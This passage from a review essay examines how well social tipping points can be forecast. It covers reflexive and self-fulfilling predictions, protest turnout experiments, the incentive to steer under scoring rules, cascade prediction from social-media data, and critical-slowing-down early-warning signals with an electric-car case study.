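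Even then, forecasters should usually be able to get close. Turnout in the clean-up example jumps sharply because 60 people have exactly the same limit. Suppose instead that their limits run from 21 to 80, with one person at each, and that each goes only if they expect fewer people than their own limit. For a forecast f between 20 and 80, turnout is then 100 − f, so a forecast of 50 comes true. Turnout is a whole number, so no real response curve is perfectly continuous, but when people's limits vary this much, the best forecast should miss by only a person or so.

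Finding an accurate forecast is harder than proving that one exists. With the varied limits, a forecast of 40 brings out 60 people. A forecaster who corrects it to 60 gets 40, and correcting it again returns the forecast to 40. The critic Roger Buck took the theorem to require that such corrections converge, but Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. A forecast of 50 is accurate even though the corrections never reach it, but the forecaster has to know the curve relating turnout to the forecast to work it out.

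Few forecasters will have that knowledge. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must also know how far people will believe the forecast, so there may be an accurate forecast that nobody can identify. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

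Repetition can make turnout easier to forecast when people prefer to do the opposite of everyone else. In Palacio-Vera's model, such people adjust their expectations after each surprise, and turnout settles if they correct only part of the error each time. In the clean-up with varied limits, residents who first expect a turnout of 40 and always correct three quarters of the error will next expect 55, then 47.5, then about 51. A monthly clean-up could therefore become predictable even if nobody believed the first forecast. This doesn't work if everyone wants to do what the others do, because almost any shared expectation can then be self-fulfilling.

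### How protesters respond

Real protests do not always resemble the walkout. In *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) surveyed 1,510 adults in Germany's four largest cities around the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. A few days before the strike, they told a random two thirds of the respondents what share of those in the same city were planning or leaning towards going (33 to 37 percent). This raised some people's expectations of turnout and lowered others'. On average, raising a person's expected turnout by one percentage point lowered their chance of going by 0.67 percentage points.

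Without the experiment, a forecaster would have got the direction of the effect wrong, because people who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to go. Presumably, enthusiasts both attend and assume that others will.

On average, respondents expected 26 percent of the sample to take part, and 11 percent did. If the response is linear, with turnout falling 0.67 points for each point that expected turnout rises, publishing the correct private forecast of 11 percent would have raised turnout to about 21 percent. A published forecast would have had to be about 17 percent to come true. These are rough estimates that extrapolate far from one average effect at one protest, but they show that an accurate private forecast can be badly wrong once people read it.

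*Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?*, by Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, found an effect in the same direction among university students in Hong Kong who were told about others' plans the day before a democracy protest. But Jarke-Neuert and colleagues describe the results of the few credible earlier tests as mixed. Free-riding is more tempting when a protest looks likely to be big enough anyway, while company matters more when the police may arrest people, so the slope probably differs between movements and between stages of the same movement. A forecaster who uses the slope from another protest could get even its sign wrong.

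### The incentive to steer

If forecasts change outcomes, a forecaster can score well by working out what people are going to do or by pushing them towards something easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these learning and steering.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Depositors read it, and the actual probability becomes

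q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are all fixed points, meaning that the actual probability matches the forecast once it is published. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q) for a forecast p and a resulting probability q. It is 0.09 for forecasts of 10 and 90 percent and 0.24 for 60 percent. A forecast of 100 percent makes the actual probability 94.6 percent and has an expected score of 0.054, the best available. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore announce that a bank run was certain and very probably cause one, even though the published probability would be about five points too high.

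Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is a general problem. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point unless it rules out some outcome completely. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to a fixed point as desired, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes, as when users leaving a messaging app choose among three rivals. In their analysis, prediction markets end up at or near fixed points. That removes much of the reward for misreporting, but it doesn't ensure that the market settles on the fixed point people would prefer.

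### False claims that a movement is winning

Organisers often say that victory is close, partly in the hope of making it true. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false signs of popularity could make songs popular, with 12,207 participants on MusicLab. After an initial period, they inverted the download counts that visitors saw, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular.

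For most songs, false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the inverted ranking did not become real across the whole market. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

This suggests that a false claim of momentum can work for a while, but is least effective against something people strongly prefer. The recovery of the best songs fits van de Rijt's account of self-correction. But employees can't try out a strike before joining it, the way listeners can judge a song in a few minutes, so false claims about a strike may go uncorrected until the day it happens, when everyone can count who came.

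The outcome after that depends on whether the support was there all along. In the walkout, the organisers may be bluffing when they claim that 80 people will take part, but the claim comes true, and the 60 who were waiting have no reason to regret joining. If those 60 instead needed to expect at least 90 participants, a claim of 95 would bring out 80 people on the first day. The 60 would see that this was fewer than they needed and stay at work the next time, and turnout would fall back to 20. They would probably also be slower to believe the organisers again.

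A false claim can also fail immediately if people are inclined to leave the work to others. If the German estimate holds more widely, exaggerating a climate protest's expected turnout by ten points would reduce actual turnout by nearly seven points. This effect could not have arisen in MusicLab, where nobody had a reason to avoid a song on the grounds that enough others were already downloading it.

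### Who hears the forecast

These response curves all assume that everyone reads and believes the forecast, which is rare. Suppose only 30 of the 60 undecided employees believe a forecast of 80, while the others still expect 20. Fifty people walk out at first, which is just enough to get the remaining 30 to join when they see it, bringing turnout to 80. If only 29 had believed the same forecast, the walkout would have stopped at 49.

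Reaching fewer people can also make a forecast more accurate. Suppose the 60 undecided residents in the original clean-up expect a turnout of 20 and so all plan to go. A forecast of 60 that reaches only 20 of them will keep those 20 at home, and 60 people will turn up, as forecast. If the forecast reached all 60 residents, only 20 people would come.

The effect of forecasting a date also depends on who reads the forecast. Employees who have been waiting for one another may treat a predicted date of 1 June as the day to act, much as Andreoni's societies used the poll. An employer that reads the same forecast may offer a pay rise on 31 May. Readers may also treat a plain count, such as a public tally of conditional pledges by AI researchers, as a forecast of how many others will act.

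Publishing a forecast matters much less when a group is far from its tipping point. A published forecast of 30 changes nothing if the employees expect 20 people to walk out, but a forecast of 52 brings out another 60 people if they expect 48. A forecaster who thinks a group is close to tipping therefore has to say whether the forecast is private or public and, if it is public, who is likely to read and believe it. A usable forecast for the walkout would be that 20 people will take part if the employees' expectations don't change, and 80 if at least 30 of the undecided come to believe that most of their colleagues will join.

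## Social-media data: predicting cascades before and after they start

Social-media data allow the largest test of whether anyone can tell which small events will become big ones. Companies have records of billions of posts, including who shared each one and when, whereas nobody has records of a million walkouts. Researchers usually test forecasts on cascades that have already ended, hiding the later shares from the forecasting model, so nobody can react to the forecast and change the outcome.

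The results depend heavily on whether the forecaster has seen the first shares. Before a post appears, the forecaster must base a prediction on its content, author or timing. Once people start sharing it, the forecaster can extrapolate from its early success. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, complain that people often treat success at the second task as evidence about the first. For example, predicting a film's total takings after its opening weekend is fairly easy, but that doesn't help anyone choose which film to make.

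### Before the first share

Martin and colleagues collected 852 million tweets from February 2015, each linking to one of 100 popular English-language websites, and counted retweets until the end of March. They trained their models on the first three weeks of tweets and tested them on the last week. Fewer than 3 percent of the tweets reached ten retweets.

Each model's score is its R², the share of the variation in cascade size that the model explains. A model that predicts the average size for every tweet scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

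Facts about the content, such as its subject and the website it came from, explained almost none of the variation. Adding how well the same link had done in earlier tweets still left R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the poster, such as the number of followers, raised R² to nearly 0.2. Adding the poster's past success, measured as the average number of retweets of their last 200 tweets, raised it to 0.42 for all tweets and 0.48 for the 183 million tweets with complete information. Past success alone predicted almost as well as all the factors combined.

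The best forecast available before a tweet appears is roughly that it will do as well as the same person's tweets usually do. This is useful for comparing people with long track records but of very little use for newcomers.

A forecast like this can be well calibrated and still predict individual tweets poorly. Martin and colleagues cite an earlier Twitter study by Bakshy and colleagues, whose model explained only about a third of the variation in size between individual cascades. But when Bakshy and colleagues grouped cascades by predicted size, the average actual sizes matched the predictions almost perfectly.

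### Missing data or chance

The unexplained half of the variation could come from missing data or from inherent unpredictability. To separate the two, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on a network of 7 million accounts whose follower counts were distributed like Twitter's. Each item had a known infectiousness, the average number of people each sharer passes it on to. They ran 1,000 cascades for every combination of 10,000 starting accounts and 800 levels of infectiousness, or 8 billion in all.

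Runs with the same starting account and the same infectiousness differ only by chance. That gives a ceiling on what even a perfectly informed forecaster could achieve:

highest possible R² = 1 − (average variance among identical runs) / (variance among all runs)

When every item was equally infectious and cascades were about as large as on Twitter, the ceiling was 0.93. The main clue is then where the item starts, since an account with a million followers reliably reaches more people than one with a hundred.

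The ceiling fell when items varied more in infectiousness. It was only 0.60 when infectiousness averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 15 percent of that average, even though the forecaster still knew each item's exact infectiousness. This is surprising, because differences between items give a forecaster more information. Martin and colleagues think the ceiling fell because variety adds some highly infectious items, whose cascades are larger but also vary much more from run to run.

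Imprecise knowledge had a similar effect. With an infectiousness of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in the forecaster's estimate grew from 20 to 30 percent of the true value.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the practical limit is probably close to what they achieved on real tweets. The simulation is good evidence that perfect data would not give perfect forecasts, but the claim that forecasts cannot do better than 0.48 is harder to support.

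The ceiling depends on how much infectiousness varies between real tweets, which nobody can observe directly. The result also may not apply to complex contagions, because a single contact was enough to pass an item on in the simulation. Adding more features barely helped, but Martin and colleagues accept that better features might be found.

### After the first shares

Almost all cascades stay small, so a model that predicts final size from the first few shares can look accurate by always predicting a small cascade. To avoid this, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, took all the cascades that had reached k shares, found the median of their final sizes, and tried to predict whether a given cascade would reach it. Half of them do by definition, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time for any k.

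This is nearly the same as asking whether the cascade will double. Cascade sizes on Facebook roughly follow a power law with an exponent α of about 2, so the share of cascades of size k that go on to reach size x is (k/x)^(α − 1), or about k/x. About half of the cascades that reach size k therefore go on to reach 2k.

Cheng and colleagues used 150,572 public photos that people and organisations uploaded to Facebook in June 2013, each with at least five reshares within 28 days. After seeing the first five reshares, their model predicted whether a photo would reach ten reshares with 79.5 percent accuracy. The table shows how well the model did with less information.

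| What the model knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 79.5% |
| Timing only | 78.0% |
| Facts about the resharers only | 73.0% |
| Everything except timing | 72.2% |
| Shape of the cascade and its network only | 67.1% |
| Facts about the original poster only | 63.7% |
| Content only | 55.8% |

Timing here includes how quickly the reshares came, whether they were speeding up, and how many people saw the photo per hour. Timing alone was almost as useful as all the information combined. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, describes the same pattern in work by Shulman and colleagues on Last.fm, Flickr, Goodreads and Twitter, where early speed accounted for nearly all of the predictability.

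Accuracy rose with k. It was easier to predict whether a photo with 25 reshares would get another 25 than whether one with five would get another five, even though that meant forecasting further ahead. But among photos that all went on to pass some minimum size, forecasts of which would become the biggest were less accurate, after the same number of reshares, when that minimum was higher. Accuracy for these photos also improved steadily with each further reshare, so there was no early point at which a forecaster had most of the useful information.

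Accuracy also depended on who started the cascade. It was above 80 percent for photos from pages, which belong to companies, celebrities and the like, but slightly under 70 percent for photos from ordinary users. Pages broadcast to a large audience of followers, while users' photos spread through longer chains of friends. A grassroots campaign probably spreads more like a user's photo.

The balanced test also doesn't reflect how rare large cascades are. Suppose 3 percent of posts become large cascades, and a model correctly classifies 80 percent of those and 80 percent of the rest. Out of 1,000 posts, it will flag 24 of the 30 that become large and 194 of the others, so only 11 percent of the posts it flags will become large.

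Cheng and colleagues also looked at copies of the same photo that different people had uploaded. The copies had very unequal success, as the same songs did in MusicLab. Given the early reshares of ten copies, their model picked the copy that would grow largest in 49.7 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Chance may decide which copy gets ahead, but an early lead is visible and tends to last.

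### Self-exciting processes

Early speed is so informative because shares cause further shares. Statisticians model this with self-exciting point processes, also called Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of new events. They first used these models for earthquakes and their aftershocks.

Suppose each share triggers n further shares on average. One initial post then leads to n direct shares, which lead to n² more, then n³, and so on. Counting the post itself, the expected total is

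1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

as long as n is below 1. If n is 0.90, the expected total is 10, and if n is 0.95, it is 20. An increase of 0.05 therefore doubles the forecast. At n = 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of people. This n is the same quantity as the gain in Watts's network model.

The number of shares so far changes the calculation only slightly. Suppose a post has 100 shares, which will directly prompt another 20. If n is 0.90, those 20 grow into 200, and the expected final count is 300. If n is 0.95, they grow into 400, and the expected final count is 500.

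To distinguish an n of 0.90 from 0.95 by two standard errors, a forecaster needs about 1,500 shares and a count of all the shares they triggered. This figure assumes that the number of shares each share triggers follows a Poisson distribution, so that the standard error of the estimate after N shares is about √(n/N).

Even a forecaster who knows n exactly faces a wide range of outcomes. Under the same Poisson assumption, the variance of the total is n/(1 − n)³. At n = 0.2, the expected total is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.6. At n = 0.9, the expected total is 10 but the standard deviation is 30, and 41 percent of posts get no shares at all. This is why a few highly infectious items reduced predictability so much in Martin and colleagues' simulation. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) describes how to simulate many possible continuations of a cascade,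 so a forecaster can report a range instead of a single misleading average.

Zhao, Erdogdu and colleagues (2015), in *SEISMIC*, applied this approach to a month of Twitter data. Their model estimates a tweet's current infectiousness from the times of its retweets and the retweeters' follower counts, and lets it change as the tweet gets older. After ten minutes, half of its forecasts of the final retweet count were within 25 percent. After an hour, half were within 15 percent, but one in 20 was off by more than 62 percent.

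These results cover only tweets that reached at least 50 retweets, and the model made no forecast before that point. It also gives no reliable forecast while n is at or above 1, which is the explosive phase that people most want to predict. Waiting quickly reduces what is left to predict, because the average tweet in the study received 75 percent of its retweets within six hours.

In the model from *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020), uncertainty about a cascade's final size, relative to that size, is proportional to √(1 − s), where s is the share of the expected total that has already happened. A forecaster who wants to halve the initial uncertainty therefore has to wait until three quarters of the expected total has happened.

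A slowdown doesn't always mean a cascade has ended, either. In *Do Cascades Recur?*, Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2016) followed Facebook cascades for much longer and found that many large ones went quiet and then surged again, helped by other copies of the same content.

### Newer models and leaked data

Since about 2017, most new forecasting models have been neural networks that learn from the order, timing and branching of shares. Their developers usually report steady progress. *CasFT* (2024), for example, reports improvements of 2.2 to 19.3 percent over the best earlier models.

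Some of this progress may come from how researchers test the models. They commonly divide cascades at random into a training set and a test set, so a model can learn from events that happened after the ones it is supposed to predict. This is a form of data leakage, because the model trains on information a real forecaster would not have. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) retested seven models with training data that came strictly before the test data. On citations of physics papers, errors were 38 to 151 percent higher than with a random split, and a much simpler model built by Peng and colleagues overtook the one that had ranked first.

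On Twitter, however, six of the seven models did slightly better with the time-ordered split, and the results for the Chinese site Weibo were mixed. The citation figures may also overstate the leakage. With the random split, models predict how a paper will do after an initial period, while with the time-ordered split they predict how papers of all ages will do in the next five years, which may be harder. Still, a reported gain of a few percent is weak evidence that a model is better if the choice of split can change errors by this much.

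Two recent studies give a better idea of what forecasters can do now. In *Early Multimodal Prediction of Cross-Lingual Meme Virality on Reddit*, Dogan, Dethlefs and Chakraborty (2025) trained models on memes posted up to 15 May 2025 and tested them on memes from the next 16 days. They scored the models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are right, averaged over stricter and looser alarm thresholds. About 5 percent of the memes counted as viral, so random guessing would score about 0.05.

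Models given only a meme's content never scored above 0.13. With all the information available, the best model scored 0.43 after 30 minutes, 0.65 after two hours and 0.80 after seven hours. At 30 minutes it relied mostly on facts about the author, the community and the meme's movement through Reddit's rankings, and by seven hours it relied mostly on the timing of reactions. The later scores are higher partly because Dogan and colleagues defined virality by total engagement and peak speed, and much of both may already be visible after seven hours.

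*Benchmarking Multi-Modal Graph-based Social Media Popularity Prediction* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts made before and after the first replies on Reddit and Bluesky. In Reddit's forum on the future, the model's predictions of how many people would join a discussion were typically off by a factor of about four when based on the original post alone, and by a factor of about two after three hours of replies. In this case, the forecast improved that much when only 16 percent of the eventual posts had appeared. Errors grew as the forecast period lengthened from four hours to 24.

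Sahu and colleagues also tried language models on the Bluesky data, both with prompting alone and with extra training. All did worse than the specialised network, which used the timing and structure of replies more directly.

### Applying this to coalitions and norms

Early growth should help forecast coalitions too, since a new member makes joining safer or more attractive for others. Coalitions also grow more slowly than retweet cascades, so a forecaster who waits for the first tenth of the members may still have months before the rest join. But nobody knows at the time whether those members are the first tenth or nearly all who will ever join.

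The numbers are also far smaller. Suppose a coalition has 30 members, and each has brought in 0.9 others on average. By the formula above, the standard error is 0.17, so the true n could plausibly be between 0.55 and 1.25. At the low end, each founding member leads to a total of about two members, and at the high end the coalition grows until it runs out of candidates. The forecaster would also have to work out who persuaded whom, which Twitter and Facebook record automatically.

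The most useful information before the start is how well a person's earlier attempts did, and this is even scarcer for coalitions. Martin and colleagues could average how widely a person's last 200 tweets spread, but nobody has founded that many coalitions.

Thresholds also make forecasting harder because n can change as a movement grows. In the walkout described earlier, if ten of the 60 undecided employees join early, nobody follows them, and n appears to be zero. If another 20 also join early, the remaining 30 all follow. A forecaster extrapolating from the early growth would have wrongly predicted that the walkout would stay small. Social-media data contain few cases like this because retweeting involves almost no effort or risk.

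Most of these studies also measure time from when somebody posts, and some include only posts that already have 5 or 50 shares. Someone forecasting a change in norms also has to predict when the first people will act and count the campaigns that never attracted anyone.

A forecaster could still adapt Cheng and colleagues' question by asking how many past coalitions that reached 30 members later reached 60. But if there were only 12 comparable cases and six of them doubled, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of doubling would run from 21 to 79 percent.

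## Time-series data: warning signals before a transition

Early shares help a forecaster only once sharing has begun. Ecologists and climate scientists have a method that is meant to work earlier and doesn't require knowing anyone's thresholds or ties. They take a long record of a single quantity, such as the number of fish in a lake or the market share of petrol cars, and look for changes in how it fluctuates. Most of these early-warning signals depend on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances when its stable state is about to disappear.

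### Why recovery slows down

Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, explain the idea with a ball in a well. In a steep well, a knocked ball soon rolls back to the bottom. As the system approaches a tipping point, the well becomes shallower and the ball takes longer to return. At the tipping point, the well disappears and the ball rolls away.

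Let λ be the recovery rate, so that a disturbance shrinks to e^(−λt) of its original size after time t, and let σ be the size of the random shocks. If both stay constant, then

variance = σ²/(2λ)

correlation between readings one time unit apart = e^(−λ)

Suppose time is measured in weeks. When λ is 1, a disturbance loses 63 percent of its size in a week, the correlation between one week's reading and the next is 0.37, and the variance is 0.5σ². When λ falls to 0.1, a disturbance loses only about 10 percent in a week. The correlation rises to 0.90, because most of last week's disturbance remains, and the variance grows tenfold to 5σ², because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Bigger shocks would also raise the variance but leave the correlation unchanged, so researchers usually look for a rise in both.

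Granovetter's model behaves in the same way if people can drop out as well as join. Each step multiplies a small disturbance to the number of rioters by the gain, g, so the correlation between successive steps is g. *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026) derives the matching recovery time, −1/ln g, for a model of people whose meanings drift apart. This recovery time grows without limit as g approaches 1. In Granovetter's crowd with an average threshold of 25, g rises from 0.21 when the standard deviation of thresholds is 10 to 0.72 at 12 and 0.91 at 12.2, just before the jump to a nearly universal riot.

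Most of the rise therefore comes late. The simplest equation for a tipping point of this kind is dx/dt = r − x², where r is the distance left to the tipping point and the recovery rate near the stable state is 2√r. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) uses this equation as the basis of its model. The table shows what happens if r falls steadily from 0.25 to zero.

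| Distance covered | Recovery rate λ | Correlation | Variance compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.73 | 3.2 times |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10 times |

If the approach to a transition takes ten years, the correlation rises only from 0.37 to 0.49 in the first five, and it reaches 0.90 about five weeks before the end. To distinguish 0.37 from 0.49 by two standard errors, a forecaster needs about 400 readings at each level. Collecting them weekly would take almost eight years at each level, which is longer than the approach allows. A forecaster using variance needs about half as many readings, but only if the shocks stay the same size. The strongest signals may never appear, because a chance fluctuation can tip a weakened system before its current stable state disappears.

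### What the method assumes

The theory requires four things:

- The system approaches the tipping point slowly compared with the time it takes to recover from a disturbance.
- It starts in a stable state, which weakens gradually.
- The shocks are small and random.
- There is a long record, with readings at regular intervals, of the thing that is losing stability.

A single large shock can push a system out of a stable state that has not been weakening, so there is no warning signal to detect. Boettiger and Hastings give the example of a sudden increase in fishing that pushes a fish population past its threshold.

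A sudden announcement leaves no time for a system to approach its tipping point slowly. Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025), in *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, accept that a global ban on sales of combustion cars could tip the market too fast for any warning signal to appear. The walkout described earlier is an even worse case, because turnout does not respond at all until expectations reach the level at which it jumps from 20 to 80, and recovery stays as fast as it could be right up to that point.

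When people hide their views, the record can show steady public support while private support falls. Even where people answer honestly, surveys are expensive and tend to be irregular, as Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) points out. Filling the gaps by interpolation artificially raises the correlation between successive readings, because the interpolated values resemble their neighbours.

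A forecaster can also miss a warning signal by tracking how fast a quantity changes instead of its level. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses systems with both a level and a speed of change, and checks its formulas against simulations. Near the tipping point, the correlation between successive readings of the level approaches 1, as usual, but the correlation between successive readings of the speed approaches e^(−ηΔ), where η is the friction in the system and Δ is the time between readings, and shows no critical slowing down. If social movements work similarly, someone who tracks weekly changes in membership could miss a signal that is visible in total membership.

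Some cascade models have no recovery to measure. In Watts's network model, people who join never leave. When the network is close to the highest density that still allows large cascades, not even medium-sized cascades occur before a large one.

### The electric-car case

The most developed social application of warning signals is to the shift from combustion cars to electric ones. Researchers studying this shift call them "early opportunity signals" because they want it to happen.

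Global Tipping Points' *Resilience change prior to the EV transition tipping point* (2023) covers combustion cars' market share from January 2009 to December 2019. In the UK, France, Germany and China, that share declined gradually and then dropped abruptly in 2020. Correlation and variance had risen beforehand in the UK, France and China, but the rise in correlation was unconvincing in Germany. In the United States, the share did not drop abruptly and neither indicator rose.

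The expected signal appeared in three of the five markets and was doubtful in a fourth, and no signal appeared in the fifth, where none was expected. These results are encouraging, but five markets are too few to estimate an error rate, and the European ones are hardly independent of one another.

In *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles*, Mercure, Lam and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same markets, combining the three European countries. They found strong upward trends in Europe and China but no consistent trend in the United States. Combining the countries hides Germany's weak result. The record is also short. They calculated each indicator over a moving 66-month window, and 11 years of data contain only two such windows that don't overlap.

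Mercure and colleagues ended every series at the start of 2020 because they knew that the drop began then. The calculation uses no later data, so someone could have done it in December 2019, but they could not have learned from the result that the drop was weeks away. The dates in the study come from a separate simulation of costs and sales, in which electric and combustion cars reach equal purchase prices in Europe and China between 2025 and 2028. Mercure and colleagues conclude that the tipping point in these markets has occurred or will occur within a few years. The University of Exeter's press release, *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China*, is less cautious and calls the shift irreversible.

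A second data set records attention instead of sales. Boulton and colleagues used daily figures from Auto Trader, the UK's largest site for car adverts, to calculate what share of advert views went to electric cars from 2018 to July 2023. Interest spiked five times: when the government announced a ban on new petrol cars, when it brought the ban forward, during a fuel shortage, and after two jumps in fuel prices. Interest took more than six times as long to fall three quarters of the way back after the fifth spike, in June 2022, as it did after the second, in November 2020.

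Correlation and variance rose too. The researchers measured each trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if an indicator always rises and −1 if it always falls. τ was 0.76 for correlation (p = 0.016) and 0.89 for variance (p < 0.001). Both indicators still rose when the researchers varied the window length and the method of removing the long-term trend. When they split the adverts by price, most of the trends were not statistically significant.

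An earlier version of this work, Global Tipping Points' *Changes detectable in other social data?* (2023), reported that recovery slowed with each successive spike and that electric cars might rapidly gain the majority of views. In the 2025 paper, recovery slows steadily only after the first two spikes, and the conclusion calls for more research. Electric cars were also far from a majority in 2023, when they accounted for 7 percent of enquiries on the site.

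The referees had doubts about the evidence. Gianluca Grimalda wrote that it would take "a big leap of faith" to expect a switch to electric cars based on four episodes of slowing down. Lennart Baumgärtner questioned the statistics, and Boulton and colleagues agreed that they could not say whether the trend across five spikes was significant. The spikes also differ in kind. High fuel prices that persist keep pushing people towards electric cars, so interest may have faded more slowly because the disturbance lasted longer.

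Baumgärtner's other main worry was the significance test for correlation and variance. It compares the real data with 10,000 random reorderings, which destroy any correlation between one day and the next. Boulton and colleagues replied that this was the purpose of the test. But a stable market also has some correlation from day to day, so a fairer comparison would be a simulated market in which that correlation stays constant. Boettiger and Hastings had criticised reordering for this reason in 2012. The 1,286 points in the correlation trend are also not independent, because each comes from a two-year window, and five and a half years of data contain fewer than three windows that don't overlap.

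Large spikes can also produce false warnings. *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) shows that when shocks come from certain distributions with very frequent extreme values, the variance never settles on a stable value and can appear to rise in a system that isn't changing. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that the spikes in their data break the assumption of purely random noise, though the rises remained when they filtered out more of the spikes.

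Their own explanation of the later upturn in interest suggests an easier way to forecast it. Sales of new electric cars jumped in 2020, and many of those cars were on three-year leases. From March 2023 they began to reach the second-hand market, which lowered prices. Anyone who knew the length of the leases could have predicted that date years ahead. But the leases can't fully explain the upturn, because interest in two of the cheaper price ranges had started to climb in December 2022.

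### Financial markets, Twitter and English banks

Results from finance are mixed. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Diks and colleagues as a successful prediction, in hindsight, of the 1987 stock market crash. *Predicting tipping points* (Global Tipping Points, 2023) lists the same study among three on economic shocks that had "varying levels of success".

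Recovery from a known shock is another possible measure of resilience. Global Tipping Points (2023) compared car sales after the 2008 financial crisis and found that they recovered faster in Denmark than in the United States, and never recovered in Greece. It treats the Greek result as evidence that the market there had very little resilience before 2008. However, the crisis hit each economy differently, and a forecaster in 2007 could not have used this evidence because sales had not yet collapsed.

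Kuehn and colleagues reported rising variance and correlation in tweets before holidays such as Halloween and Christmas. Bentley and colleagues object in *Social tipping points and Earth systems dynamics* that people simply tweet more about a holiday as it approaches. More tweets mean larger fluctuations and a stronger upward trend. The date of a holiday is also already known from the calendar, so these signals aren't needed to predict it.

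Bentley and colleagues also describe a change that came with no apparent signal. The number of banks in England grew by about 2.7 percent a year for over 150 years, peaked abruptly in 1810, and then declined by about 1.2 percent a year for two centuries. They found no contemporary observer who noticed any sign of the peak coming. The case is a better example of an unforeseen turning point than a test of critical slowing down, because a number that has been growing for 150 years is not in a stable state.

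Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers across all fields that had applied early-warning signals to real data, about 12 percent of them in the social sciences. About 68 percent of all the papers reported success and only 3 percent reported failure, with no outright failures in the social sciences. Dakos and colleagues distrust this result because journals prefer positive findings and most researchers analysed systems that they already knew had tipped. Their review also cites 2016 work by Burthe and colleagues that highlighted failures on real data.

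### The prosecutor's fallacy

Studying only the systems that tipped creates a subtler error, which *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares to a famous mistake in court. In a 1968 case, a prosecution witness calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction. In a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so a person who matches could still have a substantial chance of being innocent, even though any one innocent person is very unlikely to match.

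To show how this applies to tipping points, they simulated animal populations that die out below a critical size. Conditions stayed constant, so no tipping point was approaching and the usual indicators should not have given a warning. Even so, 266 populations eventually collapsed by chance, and in many of them variance or correlation rose strongly before the collapse.

This happens because a population can reach the critical size by chance only through a run of losses in quick succession. During such a run, each reading is close to the last and far from the average, which raises both indicators. A forecaster who saw the same run while it was happening should have expected a recovery, because the population was still being pulled strongly back towards its normal size. The rise in the indicators therefore shouldn't count as a successful warning, even though the populations did collapse.

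The same problem may arise when historians select a revolution because it succeeded. The weeks before it will tend to include an unusual run of growing protests, even if the government was no weaker than in other years when similar runs faded. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) concedes that changes caused purely by chance may never be detectable in advance.

Repeated experiments avoid the fallacy because researchers can include the runs in which no transition occurred. Andreoni's laboratory societies would allow a small test. About half abandoned the harmful norm, so researchers could check whether the indicators rose more in those societies than in the others, although 31 periods is a very short time series.

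### How many alarms are false

Signals can also be unreliable even when every assumption holds. In their other 2012 paper, Boettiger and Hastings used three records: a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank, and traces of an ice age in Antarctic ice. For each record, they fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system nearing a tipping point, then simulated 500 histories from each model. They compared rising variance as a warning signal with a method based on which model fits a history better.

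| Record | Readings | Tipping systems caught, with 5% false alarms: variance | Same: model comparison | False alarms when catching 90%: variance | Same: model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice age | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

In the water-flea and ice-age cases, rising variance did no better than chance at the stricter setting. The model comparison did much better, partly because the histories it was tested on were generated by the models it was comparing. It would not have that advantage with a protest movement, since nobody has a comparably trustworthy model of one.

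Real systems also produce these signals when no abrupt change is coming. Dakos and colleagues note that critical slowing down precedes smooth and reversible changes as well as abrupt ones. *Illusions of Criticality* (2024) shows that rising variance and slower recovery can occur without a tipping point. This happens in systems where some parts affect others much more strongly than they are affected in return, so a small disturbance grows for a while before it fades.

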